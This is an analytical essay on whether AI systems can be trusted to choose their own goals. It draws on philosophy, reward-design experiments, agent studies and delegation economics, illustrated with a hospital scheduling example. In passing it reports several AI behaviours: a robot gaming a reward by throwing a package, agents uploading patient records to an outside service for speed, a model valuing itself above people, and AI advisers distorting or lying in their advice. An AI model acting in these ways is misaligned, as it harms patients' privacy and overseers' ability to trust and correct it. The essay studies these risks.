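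Dennis noted in 2020 that AI systems with some representation of values had generally used them to limit how a goal could be pursued, rather than to select the goal. Ruling out a bad schedule is still a smaller task than deciding what the schedule should achieve.

### Whether intelligence brings better goals

The philosopher Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence does not ensure that a machine will work out a good standard for itself. If it did, people would have less reason to worry about any of these errors. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any ultimate goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could use a great deal of that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach.

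He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that wanted to be stupid might soon make itself so. But he thinks an intelligent system can have a strange goal, and borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Many people would call that irrational, but he could still be very good at planning, and would presumably schedule painful procedures for Tuesdays.

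The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people move from this to the much stronger claim that hostile AI is likely. Designers do not pick goals at random, so the range of possible goals is weak evidence of which goals machines will end up with. The thesis does show that a machine's skill at planning is not enough reason to trust its goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that great skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular ultimate goal, including human welfare.

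Philosophers were arguing about whether reason can judge goals long before computers existed. David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. In his view, reason can show a manager that a new target will make a queue longer, but it can't make the manager want a shorter queue. Immanuel Kant disagreed, arguing that reason could test whether the principle behind an action could hold for everyone. He thought a rational being could bind itself to the principles that passed, which he called giving oneself the law.

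If Hume was right, a machine's ultimate goals come from something other than its reasoning, so judging them means examining its training and instructions. Bostrom draws on Hume, but his argument doesn't depend on him, since a machine's existing desires might be strong enough to override its reasoning. Kant's view gives more reason to hope that a machine could discover that its own goal is wrong. But Kant also thought that people often know what reason requires and do something else, so even on his view a machine might recognise a better goal and not adopt it.

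Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept Bostrom's thesis for the narrow skill of finding means to an end. They deny that it holds for general intelligence of the human kind, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count sand could come to see that it was pointless, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a more intelligent machine couldn't do the same.

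In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that a machine able to reconsider its goal may not want to. A machine that cared only about paper clips might write excellent papers on ethics but not act on them, because doing so would mean fewer paper clips. Dung also points out that developers can train capable systems on almost any reward, including game scores that the systems then collect by moving in circles. He leaves open whether developers could choose rewards as freely and still produce systems with broad, real-world ability.

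*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values developed together in living things, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If the same is true of machines, it would limit the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A hospital would still have little reason to trust a machine's goals, because a machine whose intelligence had developed around its own survival might have values that are of no use to patients.

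### Machines that revise their ultimate goals

According to a standard argument, a rational machine would never change its ultimate goal. A machine whose goal is to make paper clips can expect fewer of them if its goal changes, so it has a reason to keep that goal. Bostrom allows exceptions here too. For example, a machine might adopt promise-keeping as an ultimate goal so that others will trade with it, but it would do this because the change served its existing goals.

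Totschnig thinks the argument fails for any machine with a general understanding of the world. Such a machine would understand that a goal needs some value behind it, and would keep its original goal only if the values it recognised supported it. He considers four accounts of where values come from (the objective world, reason, evolution and the individual's will) and expects a general AI to change its original goal under all of them. He claims only that this could happen in principle, not that anyone could build such a machine today. His "good news/bad news" conclusion is that we needn't fear a machine that turns everything into paper clips, but we can't expect a superhuman machine to stay under our control.

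The Ethics Blog (2022) suggests that Totschnig is projecting a human self-image onto AI. A more specific problem is that an agent can understand that a goal has no justification and pursue it anyway, as many smokers do when they keep smoking. Totschnig's conclusion follows only if the machine also cares whether its goals are justified. That concern is itself a value, and a machine built to make paper clips may not have it.

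Dennis agrees that machines may change their goals, but by accident. No machine can have a perfect model of the world, so it may do something that changes its own goal without foreseeing the effect. An accidental change gives no reason to expect the new goal to be better than the old one.

Even if Totschnig is right, a machine that can give up a bad goal can also give up a good one, so a good track record is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the hospital's software has chosen sensible targets for three years. It based those choices on its understanding of the world at the time. If it is still learning, it may decide in the fourth year that "help the sickest patients first" means something else, or that it was never a good principle.

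## What tests of machine-chosen goals have found

Researchers have tested what goals machines choose now, though nobody can say how a machine would interpret its principles after four years. These tests can show whether a machine's goal did better than a person's only if people set a higher standard beforehand by which to judge them. Without that standard, researchers can describe what the machine chose and compare it with what people chose, but they cannot say which choice was better.

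Machines have done best in tests with a fixed standard. Most of these tests concern lower-level goals, such as a robot's reward function or the next experiment in a research project.

### Reward functions written by language models

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots, with tasks such as handing over an object or turning a cup. This is the optimal reward problem again, with a language model proposing the candidates. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of each task and the simulator's code, and it wrote 16 reward functions. They trained a robot on each one and scored its performance with a formula from the task's creators. They then gave GPT-4 the best of the 16 and a record of the training, and it wrote 16 more. Each search lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, for a total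 of 400 candidates.

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's reward functions with those written by the tasks' designers, who were active researchers in the field. They report that Eureka's outperformed the designers' on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. The 83% seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka beat or matched the designers on all 9 tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29 (83%).

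The training settings suited the experts' reward functions, but Eureka had a bigger advantage because it could try hundreds of candidates and keep whichever scored highest on the same formula that decided the final comparison. An expert with decent support would also have had such a search. Ma and colleagues came close to testing this by starting some searches from the experts' reward functions. The resulting reward functions beat both the experts' originals and those Eureka wrote unaided on every task they tried. Ma and colleagues suspect that people are good at knowing which features of a situation matter but worse at turning them into a formula, which would fit the experts' mistakes in the food-and-water experiment.

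Eureka's success also depended on the formula being right. In another test, the researchers taught a simulated humanoid to run, once using the formula and once using a person's written comments on its attempts. They showed videos of both runners to 20 people unconnected to the project, and a large majority preferred the one trained with comments, which was a bit slower but had a safer and steadier gait. Eureka had found a reward function that worked very well by the formula's measure, but the formula left out something people cared about.

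Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found a cruder example in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stand behind it, and stay in contact with it while pushing it to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward function learned to throw the package instead. Throwing it counts as a success if the formula checks only where the package ends up.

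Their own system splits the instruction into steps, has a model watch videos of the robot and mark each step, and then rewrites the reward function to fix whatever went wrong. On four humanoid tasks, its robots succeeded about as often as Eureka's and followed the instructions more closely. Both systems had the same instructions, so the improvement presumably came from checking the robot's behaviour against all of them. Some of the improvement may be an artefact of the marking, though. GPT-5 marked the videos during the search for a reward function and GPT-4.1 marked them in the final comparison, so the search may partly have favoured behaviour that such models mark highly.

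In all of these cases, people decided what counted as doing well. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, point out that Eureka can't define its own measures of performance, and describe a system intended to do so. Given a description of the machine and its objective, the system writes these measures and uses them to choose between reward functions. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better.

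They also found that the average candidate failed, so the system needed several runs to find a good one. If most candidates are bad, the result depends heavily on recognising the good one, which the system has to do using its own measures. Suppose the hospital's managers told such a system to "run the emergency department well" and it chose the average wait as its measure. It would then search for the best way to shorten the average wait, and might well choose a reward function that leads to Schedule A, with its 6 missed urgent cases a week.

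Researchers have kept improving these systems. *RF-Agent* (2026) still includes expert-written reward functions among its comparisons, while *MLREF* (2026) uses Eureka and RF-Agent as baselines. MLREF also runs its whole procedure three times on each task and keeps the reward function from the best run. Beating an earlier system is a reasonable test of progress, but a hospital can't use that result to judge how the new system compares with a well-supported person.

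### Choosing the next step in research

A research project involves choosing many more goals than a robot task does. In a project published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80% (invented figures), a method that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap.

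Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, at a computing cost of about $18,000. Their 800 hours of combined running time was around ten times what the two researchers would have worked at 40 hours each. The agents came up with their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, so they set many intermediate goals and set them well, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic deploys.

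Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better direction than a researcher had. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended questions, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour. Several Claude models were given the work up to each of those moments and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The judge rated the model's step better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

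Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% is not the chance that Claude chooses better than a researcher in general. Suppose someone picked out 129 days when a weather forecaster had predicted sun and it rained. A rival who tossed a coin to choose between sun and rain would beat the forecaster on about half of those days, with no skill at forecasting.

Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The two results allow a rough calculation. If a share *p* of a researcher's decisions are missteps like the 129, the rest are strong moves, and the 20% holds for Mythos Preview, then the judge would prefer the model's step this often:

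0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*)

This passes 50% only when *p* is above about 0.68, so the model would do better than the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were missteps, which seems unlikely. But most real decisions probably fall between a clear misstep and a strong move, and Anthropic reported no result for those.

Using Claude as the judge is a further problem, because a model may favour suggestions that resemble what it would have written. The 20% result is evidence against a strong bias, since a judge that always preferred Claude's suggestions would have done so there too. A milder bias could still account for part of the 64%.

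Even an impartial judge would have had trouble, because nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge could see what went wrong with the real detour, but not what might have gone wrong with the suggested plan. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure, since every model was tested on the same moments and was equally hard to judge. The rise suggests that Claude is getting better at this, but it doesn't show how good Claude is.

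Anthropic reports these results alongside the large gaps it still sees in Claude's choice of goals. It says people are, for now, better at picking worthwhile problems, deciding which findings to believe and noticing dead ends. The 129 moments are mostly evidence about noticing dead ends, because the researchers had already chosen the problem.

### Agents with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models no task and told them they could do what they wanted. Each agent could store notes and send messages to a human operator. It worked in cycles, and what it wrote at the end of one cycle became a private note to itself at the start of the next. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, for a total of 18 runs. Szeider sorted them into three patterns:

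| What the agent did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gave itself projects and carried them out | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Ran experiments on its own thinking | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Developed theories about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

One o3 run started with ant colonies, whose chemical trails have inspired methods for finding short routes. The agent proposed adding a repellent trail to mark bad routes. It wrote an algorithm and a program to test it, but it could not run the program, so it traced the steps by reasoning and found four bugs. In one Gemini run, the agent predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes.

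GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 each did the same sort of thing in all three runs, which could mean that these models have settled inclinations. But three runs is very few, and Szeider used low settings for "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, so repeated runs were likely to resemble each other. (Grok 4 managed to do something different each time even with the temperature at zero.)

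The prompt wasn't neutral either. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and as existing in cycles with a lasting memory, a situation likely to prompt reflection on its own nature. In the Gemini run, the operator also supplied examples of emergence, and the agent applied them to itself. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, not real self-awareness.

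The much smaller model that Nachkov and colleagues tested mostly set itself beginners' programming exercises. Users could steer it towards more novel tasks, but it didn't save their advice, so the effect soon wore off. Repellent ant trails are a more interesting choice than a leap-year checker, which may mean that stronger models set themselves better tasks. But the two experiments used different prompts and tools, and neither had a standard for what made a task worth doing. A hospital that left its software idle overnight might get a project plan or an essay on the nature of memory, depending on which company's model it had bought. To judge whether either was a waste, the hospital would first have to decide what the spare time was for.

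### Choosing from the same goals as people

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared five models' choices with those of 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, a player picked one of six potions to attempt, chose ingredients in order, and found out whether the recipe was right. Some potions needed two ingredients and others four, and some recipes gave clues to others. Nobody told the players which potions to attempt. At the end, they faced a surprise test on all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the first six.

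People varied a lot, but they tended to learn one recipe after another and then practise them in rotation. They succeeded on 40% of turns during the game and on 64% of test questions about the six potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game and worse on the test. Both models tended to find a potion they could make and keep making it. A player who fails 14 times, then finds one recipe and repeats it for the other 130 turns, succeeds on 90% of turns and finishes the game knowing one of the six recipes.

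Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, also tended to choose whichever potion came first on the list, which is harder to defend because the order meant nothing. Claude also did surprisingly badly throughout. Asking models to reason step by step raised their scores during the game, but most of their differences from people remained. Asking them to act like the students who had played the game changed little.

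Gemini was the main exception among the five models. It chose easy potions about as often as people did, and it learned more from its chosen goals than most people did. Its score on the six potions was nearly perfect, well above the human average.

Whether GPT-5 chose badly depends on what the game was for. If the point was to produce potions, it was right to stick with a recipe that worked. Its choice looks short-sighted only if the point was to learn, but the players didn't know there would be a test. Molinaro and colleagues accept that matching human choices isn't always desirable. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made it explore less. However, they reached the same conclusions when the newer GPT-5.4 played the version of the game that people had played.

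*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the potion experiment in arguing that automated goal-setting is problematic because AI systems lack "human-like task prioritization". An experiment with six potions is limited evidence for such a broad claim. It found that most models choose differently from people, but an employer would want to know whether they choose worse.

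The same article mentions a study by Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) that seems more relevant to work. People were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals written by an AI because they felt more ownership of their own, even though the AI's goals were just as relevant and better formulated. A machine could therefore choose a better target for the hospital's staff and still get a worse result if they don't regard it as theirs, though this would not apply if software booked the operations itself.

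### The preferences that models express

A model might also choose goals based on preferences it picked up in training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences by repeatedly asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then checking whether their answers were consistent. For example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If a model's answers are consistent enough, researchers can predict most of its choices by assigning each outcome a single number, called a utility.

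The researchers found that larger models gave more consistent answers. Some of the preferences were alarming, including a model valuing itself above people, which its developers presumably never intended. If these preferences are real, a model left to choose its own goals would have a standard for judging them, but that standard could be bad.

Others doubt that the preferences are stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the preferences models express can change considerably with the format of the question. Forcing a choice also produces an answer whether or not the model has a preference. Suppose the hospital's software is asked to choose between "shortest average wait" and "fewest missed urgent cases", and picks whichever is listed first. A researcher who always listed them in the same order would mistake this habit for a firm preference.

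Even a stable preference might have no effect on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests this by having models write texts such as technical incident reports for a supposed competition, in which a sponsor will fund some outcome if the model's entry wins. A model that cares about the outcome has a reason to write a better report. For comparison, the researchers kept the outcome the same and urged the model to try as hard as it could. The paper describes a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. This gap makes the alarming preferences somewhat less worrying, because a model may not act on them, but it also makes the good ones less useful, since a model that says it cares most about patients may not work any harder for them.

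### Agents that exceed their task

Agents have also adopted goals that the people they act for would have ruled out, without being asked to choose goals. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents in everyday situations where nobody asks for anything harmful. In one scenario, patients are pouring into a hospital, and an AI system that summarises their records has fallen behind. The system also has a tool for uploading files to an outside service, and the harmful choice is to send the records there to get them processed faster.

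An agent that does this still has the ultimate goal it was given, to help the doctors. Its mistake is in the intermediate goal, because it pursues speed at the expense of the patients' privacy. The managers probably never mentioned privacy, just as they forgot to mention urgent cases when they asked for the shortest average wait. A human clerk would most likely have known to protect privacy without being told.

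Chen and colleagues found harmful choices of this general sort across the models they tested, and found more when the scenarios were detailed. Telling the agents to behave safely did not reliably prevent these choices. But the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out such behaviour, and they used language models to help write the scenarios and to judge the results, with some human checking. The study is better evidence that agents can make these choices than of how often they would do so in a working hospital.

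The harm came from the intermediate goal the agent adopted to help the doctors, a target any manager would have approved. A hospital therefore could not rule out such choices by approving a list of targets beforehand.

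## When handing over the choice of goal is expected to pay

Managers have long handed decisions to employees whose aims differ from their own, because employees often know things that managers don't. Economists have studied such delegation for decades, and much of their work builds on Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) describes the manager's choice as a tradeoff between loss of control and loss of information. If the manager delegates, the employee may choose something the manager would have rejected, but a manager who keeps the decision makes it without much of what the employee knows.

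The same reasoning applies to a machine that chooses goals, as long as somebody has decided on the higher standard. The calculations take the managers' standard as given and compare how closely each chooser would meet it.

### How much misalignment is tolerable

Suppose the hospital has to decide how much weight its theatre list gives to urgency. At 0, the patient who has waited longest goes first, and at 1, the most urgent case goes first regardless of the wait. The best weight depends on who is on the list this month, and the managers haven't had time to look, so to them every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The loss from a wrong weight is the square of its distance from the best one, so an error of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01 and an error of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04.

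The managers do best by choosing 0.5, which gives them an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The software can calculate the best weight exactly from all the patients' records, but it always sets the weight too high by some amount *b*, perhaps because its developers cared more about urgency than this hospital does. Its loss is always *b*². Letting it choose is better if *b*² is less than 1/12, so *b* must be below about 0.29. The software could be off by more than a quarter of the scale and still do better on average than the managers.

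That margin shrinks as the managers learn more. If they spend a morning with the waiting list and learn which half of the scale the best weight is in, they can choose 0.25 or 0.75 and lose only 1/48, or about 0.021. The software then has to be within 0.14 of the best weight to beat them. If they can narrow it down to a quarter of the scale, the software has to be within 0.07. Each time the managers halve their uncertainty, they should also halve the misalignment they accept.

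In practice the managers won't know *b*. Suppose the software's error averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Its expected loss is 0.35², or 0.1225, compared with the managers' 0.083, so the hospital would be better off guessing even though the software is unbiased on average. The errors don't cancel out, because giving urgency too little weight in May doesn't help the patients who were harmed when it got too much in April.

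### Taking advice instead

The managers could instead ask the software for its recommendation and make the decision themselves. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared asking a better-informed agent for advice with handing that agent control. He found that handing over control is better as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

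Surprisingly, the managers can't get all of the software's information by keeping control and asking for advice, because an adviser with its own aims will distort the advice. Suppose the software wants a weight 0.1 higher than the best one, and the managers know this. If they believed whatever number it gave, it would add 0.1 to the best weight. They would learn to subtract 0.1, so it would add more, and soon the exact number would mean nothing.

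The software can still give credible but vaguer advice by reporting only whether the best weight is below or above 0.3. The managers then choose the middle of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. If the best weight is exactly 0.3, the weight that best serves the software's objective is 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so misreporting gains it nothing. The managers' expected loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.1², or 0.01, if they had let the software choose.

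Dessein's result depends on the agent distorting its advice strategically and the principal knowing how far apart their aims are. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that it doesn't always hold when the agent's private information also determines how far the two disagree, and in which direction. People using an AI system are usually unsure of both the size and the direction of the disagreement.

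Real advisers may also be more honest than the theory assumes. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran a laboratory experiment in which a manager had to pick one of three projects and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. The two wanted the same project in three of the four. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests agreed with the manager's and distorted it mainly when they didn't. Managers often kept the decision and relied on the worker's advice, and they were not reliably more willing to delegate when conflict was less likely.

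If the hospital's software reported the best weight honestly, the managers could adopt it and lose nothing, even though the software itself would have chosen a weight 0.1 too high. A machine with poor aims and honest reports is therefore more useful for advice than for choosing the goal. The hospital would need evidence that the reports are honest, though, and the fact that the software answers questions doesn't provide it.

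### Having the final say

Keeping the decision may also give people less control than they think. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A principal who has the right to overrule an agent but doesn't know enough to judge the agent's proposal will usually approve it, which leaves the agent with real authority. This is especially likely when the principal is overloaded.

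The model lets us calculate the value of having the final say. Suppose the best target is worth 100 to the hospital, and the software's preferred target is worth 80 on average. The managers work out the best target themselves 20% of the time, and the software finds its preferred target 90% of the time.

If the managers keep the final say, they choose their own target whenever they have found one, which contributes 0.2 × 100 = 20. Otherwise they approve whatever the software has found, which contributes 0.8 × 0.9 × 80 = 57.6, for a total of 77.6. If they hand over the decision, the software chooses its own target whenever it has found one, which contributes 0.9 × 80 = 72. Otherwise it accepts the managers' suggestion if they have one, which adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2, for a total of 74. Keeping the final say adds only 3.6, because it changes the choice only when both sides have found a target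 and they disagree.

Aghion and Tirole's main reason for giving up even that much is that people put less effort into proposals a superior may overrule. Suppose a human assistant would find a good target 60% of the time if the managers kept the final say, and 80% of the time if the assistant had it. With the other figures unchanged, handing over the decision would raise the hospital's expected result from 58.4 to 68. Software presumably searches just as hard either way, so this argument for delegation is much weaker for machines. Saving the managers the time it takes to find a target themselves is still a good reason to delegate.

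Another assumption of the model is that the agent's preferred project leaves the principal no worse off than doing nothing. That is often reasonable when the agent is a division manager who wants a slightly larger office. But a machine might choose a goal that does real damage, and a manager who approves everything would not prevent it, even if the hospital's rules require human oversight.

### Misjudging the machine

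These calculations all use the machine's true misalignment, but people have to decide using their own estimate of it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested how good such estimates are. Participants made a series of economic choices, for example between a safe reward and a risky one, and then predicted what a chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus if their prediction was close enough to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

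In a study by He and colleagues, people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a set of problems. On every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's actual choice. Individuals also tended to predict that it would choose as they had. The study found no evidence that people with more experience of such systems predicted any better.

GPT-4o is an old model, and He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect. They think people's tendency to project their own preferences onto the machine is more likely to last, because people who disagree with each other can't all be right about what the same machine will do.

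This kind of mistake can reverse the hospital's decision. Suppose the software aims too high by 0.35, but the managers see only half of that error. They expect to lose 0.175², or about 0.031, if they hand over the choice, and 0.083 if they keep it. So they hand it over and lose 0.35², or 0.1225, which is more than they expected to lose by choosing themselves.

Improving the software can then make the hospital worse off. He and colleagues derive this possibility from their model, and a simple numerical example reproduces it. If the software is off by 0.7, the managers think it is off by 0.35, keep the choice themselves and lose 0.083. After the developers improve it to 0.4, the managers think it is off by 0.2 and expect a loss of 0.04, so they hand over the choice and lose 0.16. The software is now much better aligned, but still not well enough to justify handing over the choice.

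People can also be wrong about whether the machine's goal is to help them. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies advice from an AI that may be perfectly aligned with its user or working against them. In its example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment. A correct treatment scores 1, an unnecessary one scores −1, and no treatment scores 0. The AI receives one extra fact about each patient, which divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%.

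At best, the smaller group is exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The result is worth 0.4 per patient. At worst, the AI lies, reporting that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. The doctors treat everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it, and lose 0.6 per patient. Hospital records wouldn't expose the lie, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%, the overall rate in the records.

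Without the AI, the best policy is to treat nobody, which scores 0. If the best and worst cases were the only possibilities, consulting the AI would be worthwhile only for someone at least 60% confident that it was on their side. Fudenberg and Liang show more generally that giving the AI more information improves the best case and worsens the worst case, though people can cap the harm by limiting the share of patients it can affect. Doubts about the AI's aims therefore matter at least as much when it is better informed, since it would also be better at misleading people.

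### Rare large errors

A machine that is almost always right can still be the worse choice. Suppose the hospital is setting the number of nurses on a shift, where errors can be larger than on a scale from 0 to 1, and the loss is the square of the error. A manager is always off by 1, so the loss is 1 each time. The software is exactly right 99 times in 100 and off by 12 the other time. Its average error is only 0.12, but its average loss is 144/100, or 1.44, so the manager does better.

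A trial could easily miss the software's large errors. If the hospital tries the software on 50 shifts, it has a 61% chance of making no mistakes (0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times). The managers would then be comparing software with a perfect record to a person who was wrong every time. They would need about 300 shifts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one large error.

The manager does better only because the loss is squared. If an error of 12 were twelve times as bad as an error of 1, the software would do better, with an average loss of 0.12 against 1. Squaring seems roughly right for nurses, since a shift that is one nurse short will be tiring and one that is twelve short may have to close the ward. It would make less sense for a stationery order. The comparison means nothing until somebody decides how much worse a large error is than a small one, and that decision is part of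 the higher standard. In Dessein (2000), an earlier version of Dessein's paper, the benefits of delegation also depend on the principal's aversion to risk.

### Goals that people can correct

The comparison also changes if a goal stays in force for some time. Suppose the hospital adopts a target for ten months. The managers' target is off by 1 and causes a loss of 1 a month, but they notice and fix it after two months, for a total loss of 2. The software's target is off by only 0.6 and causes a loss of 0.36 a month, but if nobody can change it, the total loss is 3.6. The hospital would therefore do better with the managers' target, even though the software's was initially more accurate.

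The result depends on how quickly the managers notice their mistake, since taking four months would have meant a loss of 4. If they could also correct the software's target after two months, the loss from it would be only 0.72, well below the loss from their own. The example is therefore an argument against goals that people can't change, whether managers or software chose them.

Even when people can change a goal, they may have little reason to. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which the agent goes ahead without approval and the principal can step in afterwards at a high cost. A sensible principal steps in only when the remaining loss exceeds the cost of doing so. After two months, the software's target will cause another 8 × 0.36 = 2.88 of damage. If reversing it costs 3, because the hospital has already retrained its staff and signed contracts, the managers should leave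 the target in place. If an error is small enough and has an end date, fixing it may never be worth the disruption.

A target tends to become harder to reverse as an organisation adapts to it, and it would be harder still if the machine resisted correction. If people permanently lost control of a machine's ultimate values, they could not stop the losses from a badly chosen goal.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

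*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these considerations in a framework for judging when a principal, Alice, should let an agent, Bob, decide for her. It evaluates Bob on his accuracy (how good his beliefs are), his alignment with Alice's values, and his reach (the range of problems and options available to him).

Trusting Bob with every possible decision requires almost perfect alignment. Alice would have to come to share his preferences if she learned exactly what he believes and wants. Suppose that, even after learning this, she would prefer option A while Bob prefers option B. Herrmann and colleagues construct a choice between A and B that matters only if Bob really does have those beliefs and wants, with both options leading to the same result otherwise. Bob's preference for B can then only hurt Alice, so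 there is at least one decision she shouldn't give him. The argument works for any disagreement, however small.

A hospital can set a less demanding test for software that plans next week's theatre list. It needs to know how well the software plans theatre lists, and disagreements about other things may never matter.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on rain. Suppose somebody will offer Alice a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks rain is 50% likely, so she would buy at any price below 0.50. Bob is underconfident. He puts the chance of rain at 60% on days when it is certain to rain and at 40% on days when it is certain not to. He buys if the price is below his estimate.

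At a price of 0.55, Alice wouldn't buy and would gain nothing. Bob would buy only on rainy days, which are half of all days, and gain 0.45 on each, for an average of 0.225. Between 0.40 and 0.60 he always does better than she would alone, and outside that range he makes the same choices she would. So she should let him handle the bet whatever the ticket costs. They would still disagree if Bob said 60% and the ticket cost 0.90. Alice would know that rain was certain and want to buy the ticket for a sure gain of 0.10, but Bob would refuse.

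Alice and Bob want the same thing in the rain example, but Herrmann and colleagues also give an example in which they want different things. Alice can open a box containing −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she would always open it. Bob first looks in a different box, which tells him one value that isn't in Alice's box.

If Bob wants what Alice wants, he opens the box when the average of the two remaining values is positive. If he is misaligned, he values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability.

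| Value Bob rules out | Bob shares Alice's values | Bob overvalues opening by 4 | Bob undervalues opening by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | Opens | Opens | Leaves it shut |
| 8 | Leaves it shut | Opens | Leaves it shut |
| Alice's average payoff | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

Delegating to an aligned Bob is worth 2.33, more than Alice gets by deciding for herself, because Bob has extra information. Delegating to the misaligned Bob is worth the average of 2.00 and 1.83, which is 23/12, or about 1.92, slightly less than Alice gets by deciding for herself. The preprint scores him by a different method, and its score omits some gains listed in its own table, but it correctly concludes that Alice shouldn't delegate.

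The example also shows that some misalignment is harmless. If Bob overvalued opening the box by half a point, he would make the same choices as an aligned Bob, because the error is too small to change any of them. Even when he overvalues it by 4, he only does what Alice would have done anyway. All of the harm comes from the Bob who is too reluctant and passes up boxes worth opening.

Alice doesn't need to be sure of Bob's values either. If he is aligned with probability *p* and misaligned otherwise, her expected payoff from letting him decide is (28/12)*p* + (23/12)(1 − *p*), which is more than 2 whenever *p* is above 20%. She could think that Bob is probably misaligned and still be right to delegate, because even the misaligned Bob gives her an expected payoff only slightly below 2. If one of the boxes had a payoff of −500, she would have to redo the calculation.

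The range of options available to an agent can matter more than its accuracy or alignment. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can be offered only three boxes, while Bob can be offered those and two more. Alice's boxes have expected payoffs of 2, 0 and 0, since she would leave the third one shut, and Bob's additional boxes have expected payoffs of 2.5 and 5. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice can expect 0.67 by choosing for herself and 1.90 by letting Bob choose. Even if Bob kept 1 each time, she would still gain from handing over the choice.

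Hospital software has extra reach if it can compare thousands of possible schedules overnight or find free operating theatres across the region. But extra reach can also make a machine more dangerous. The record-summarising agents that Chen and colleagues tested could send patients' files to an outside service, so their options included a serious breach of privacy. Herrmann and colleagues accept that an agent with access to much worse options may not be worth using, even if its judgement is good.

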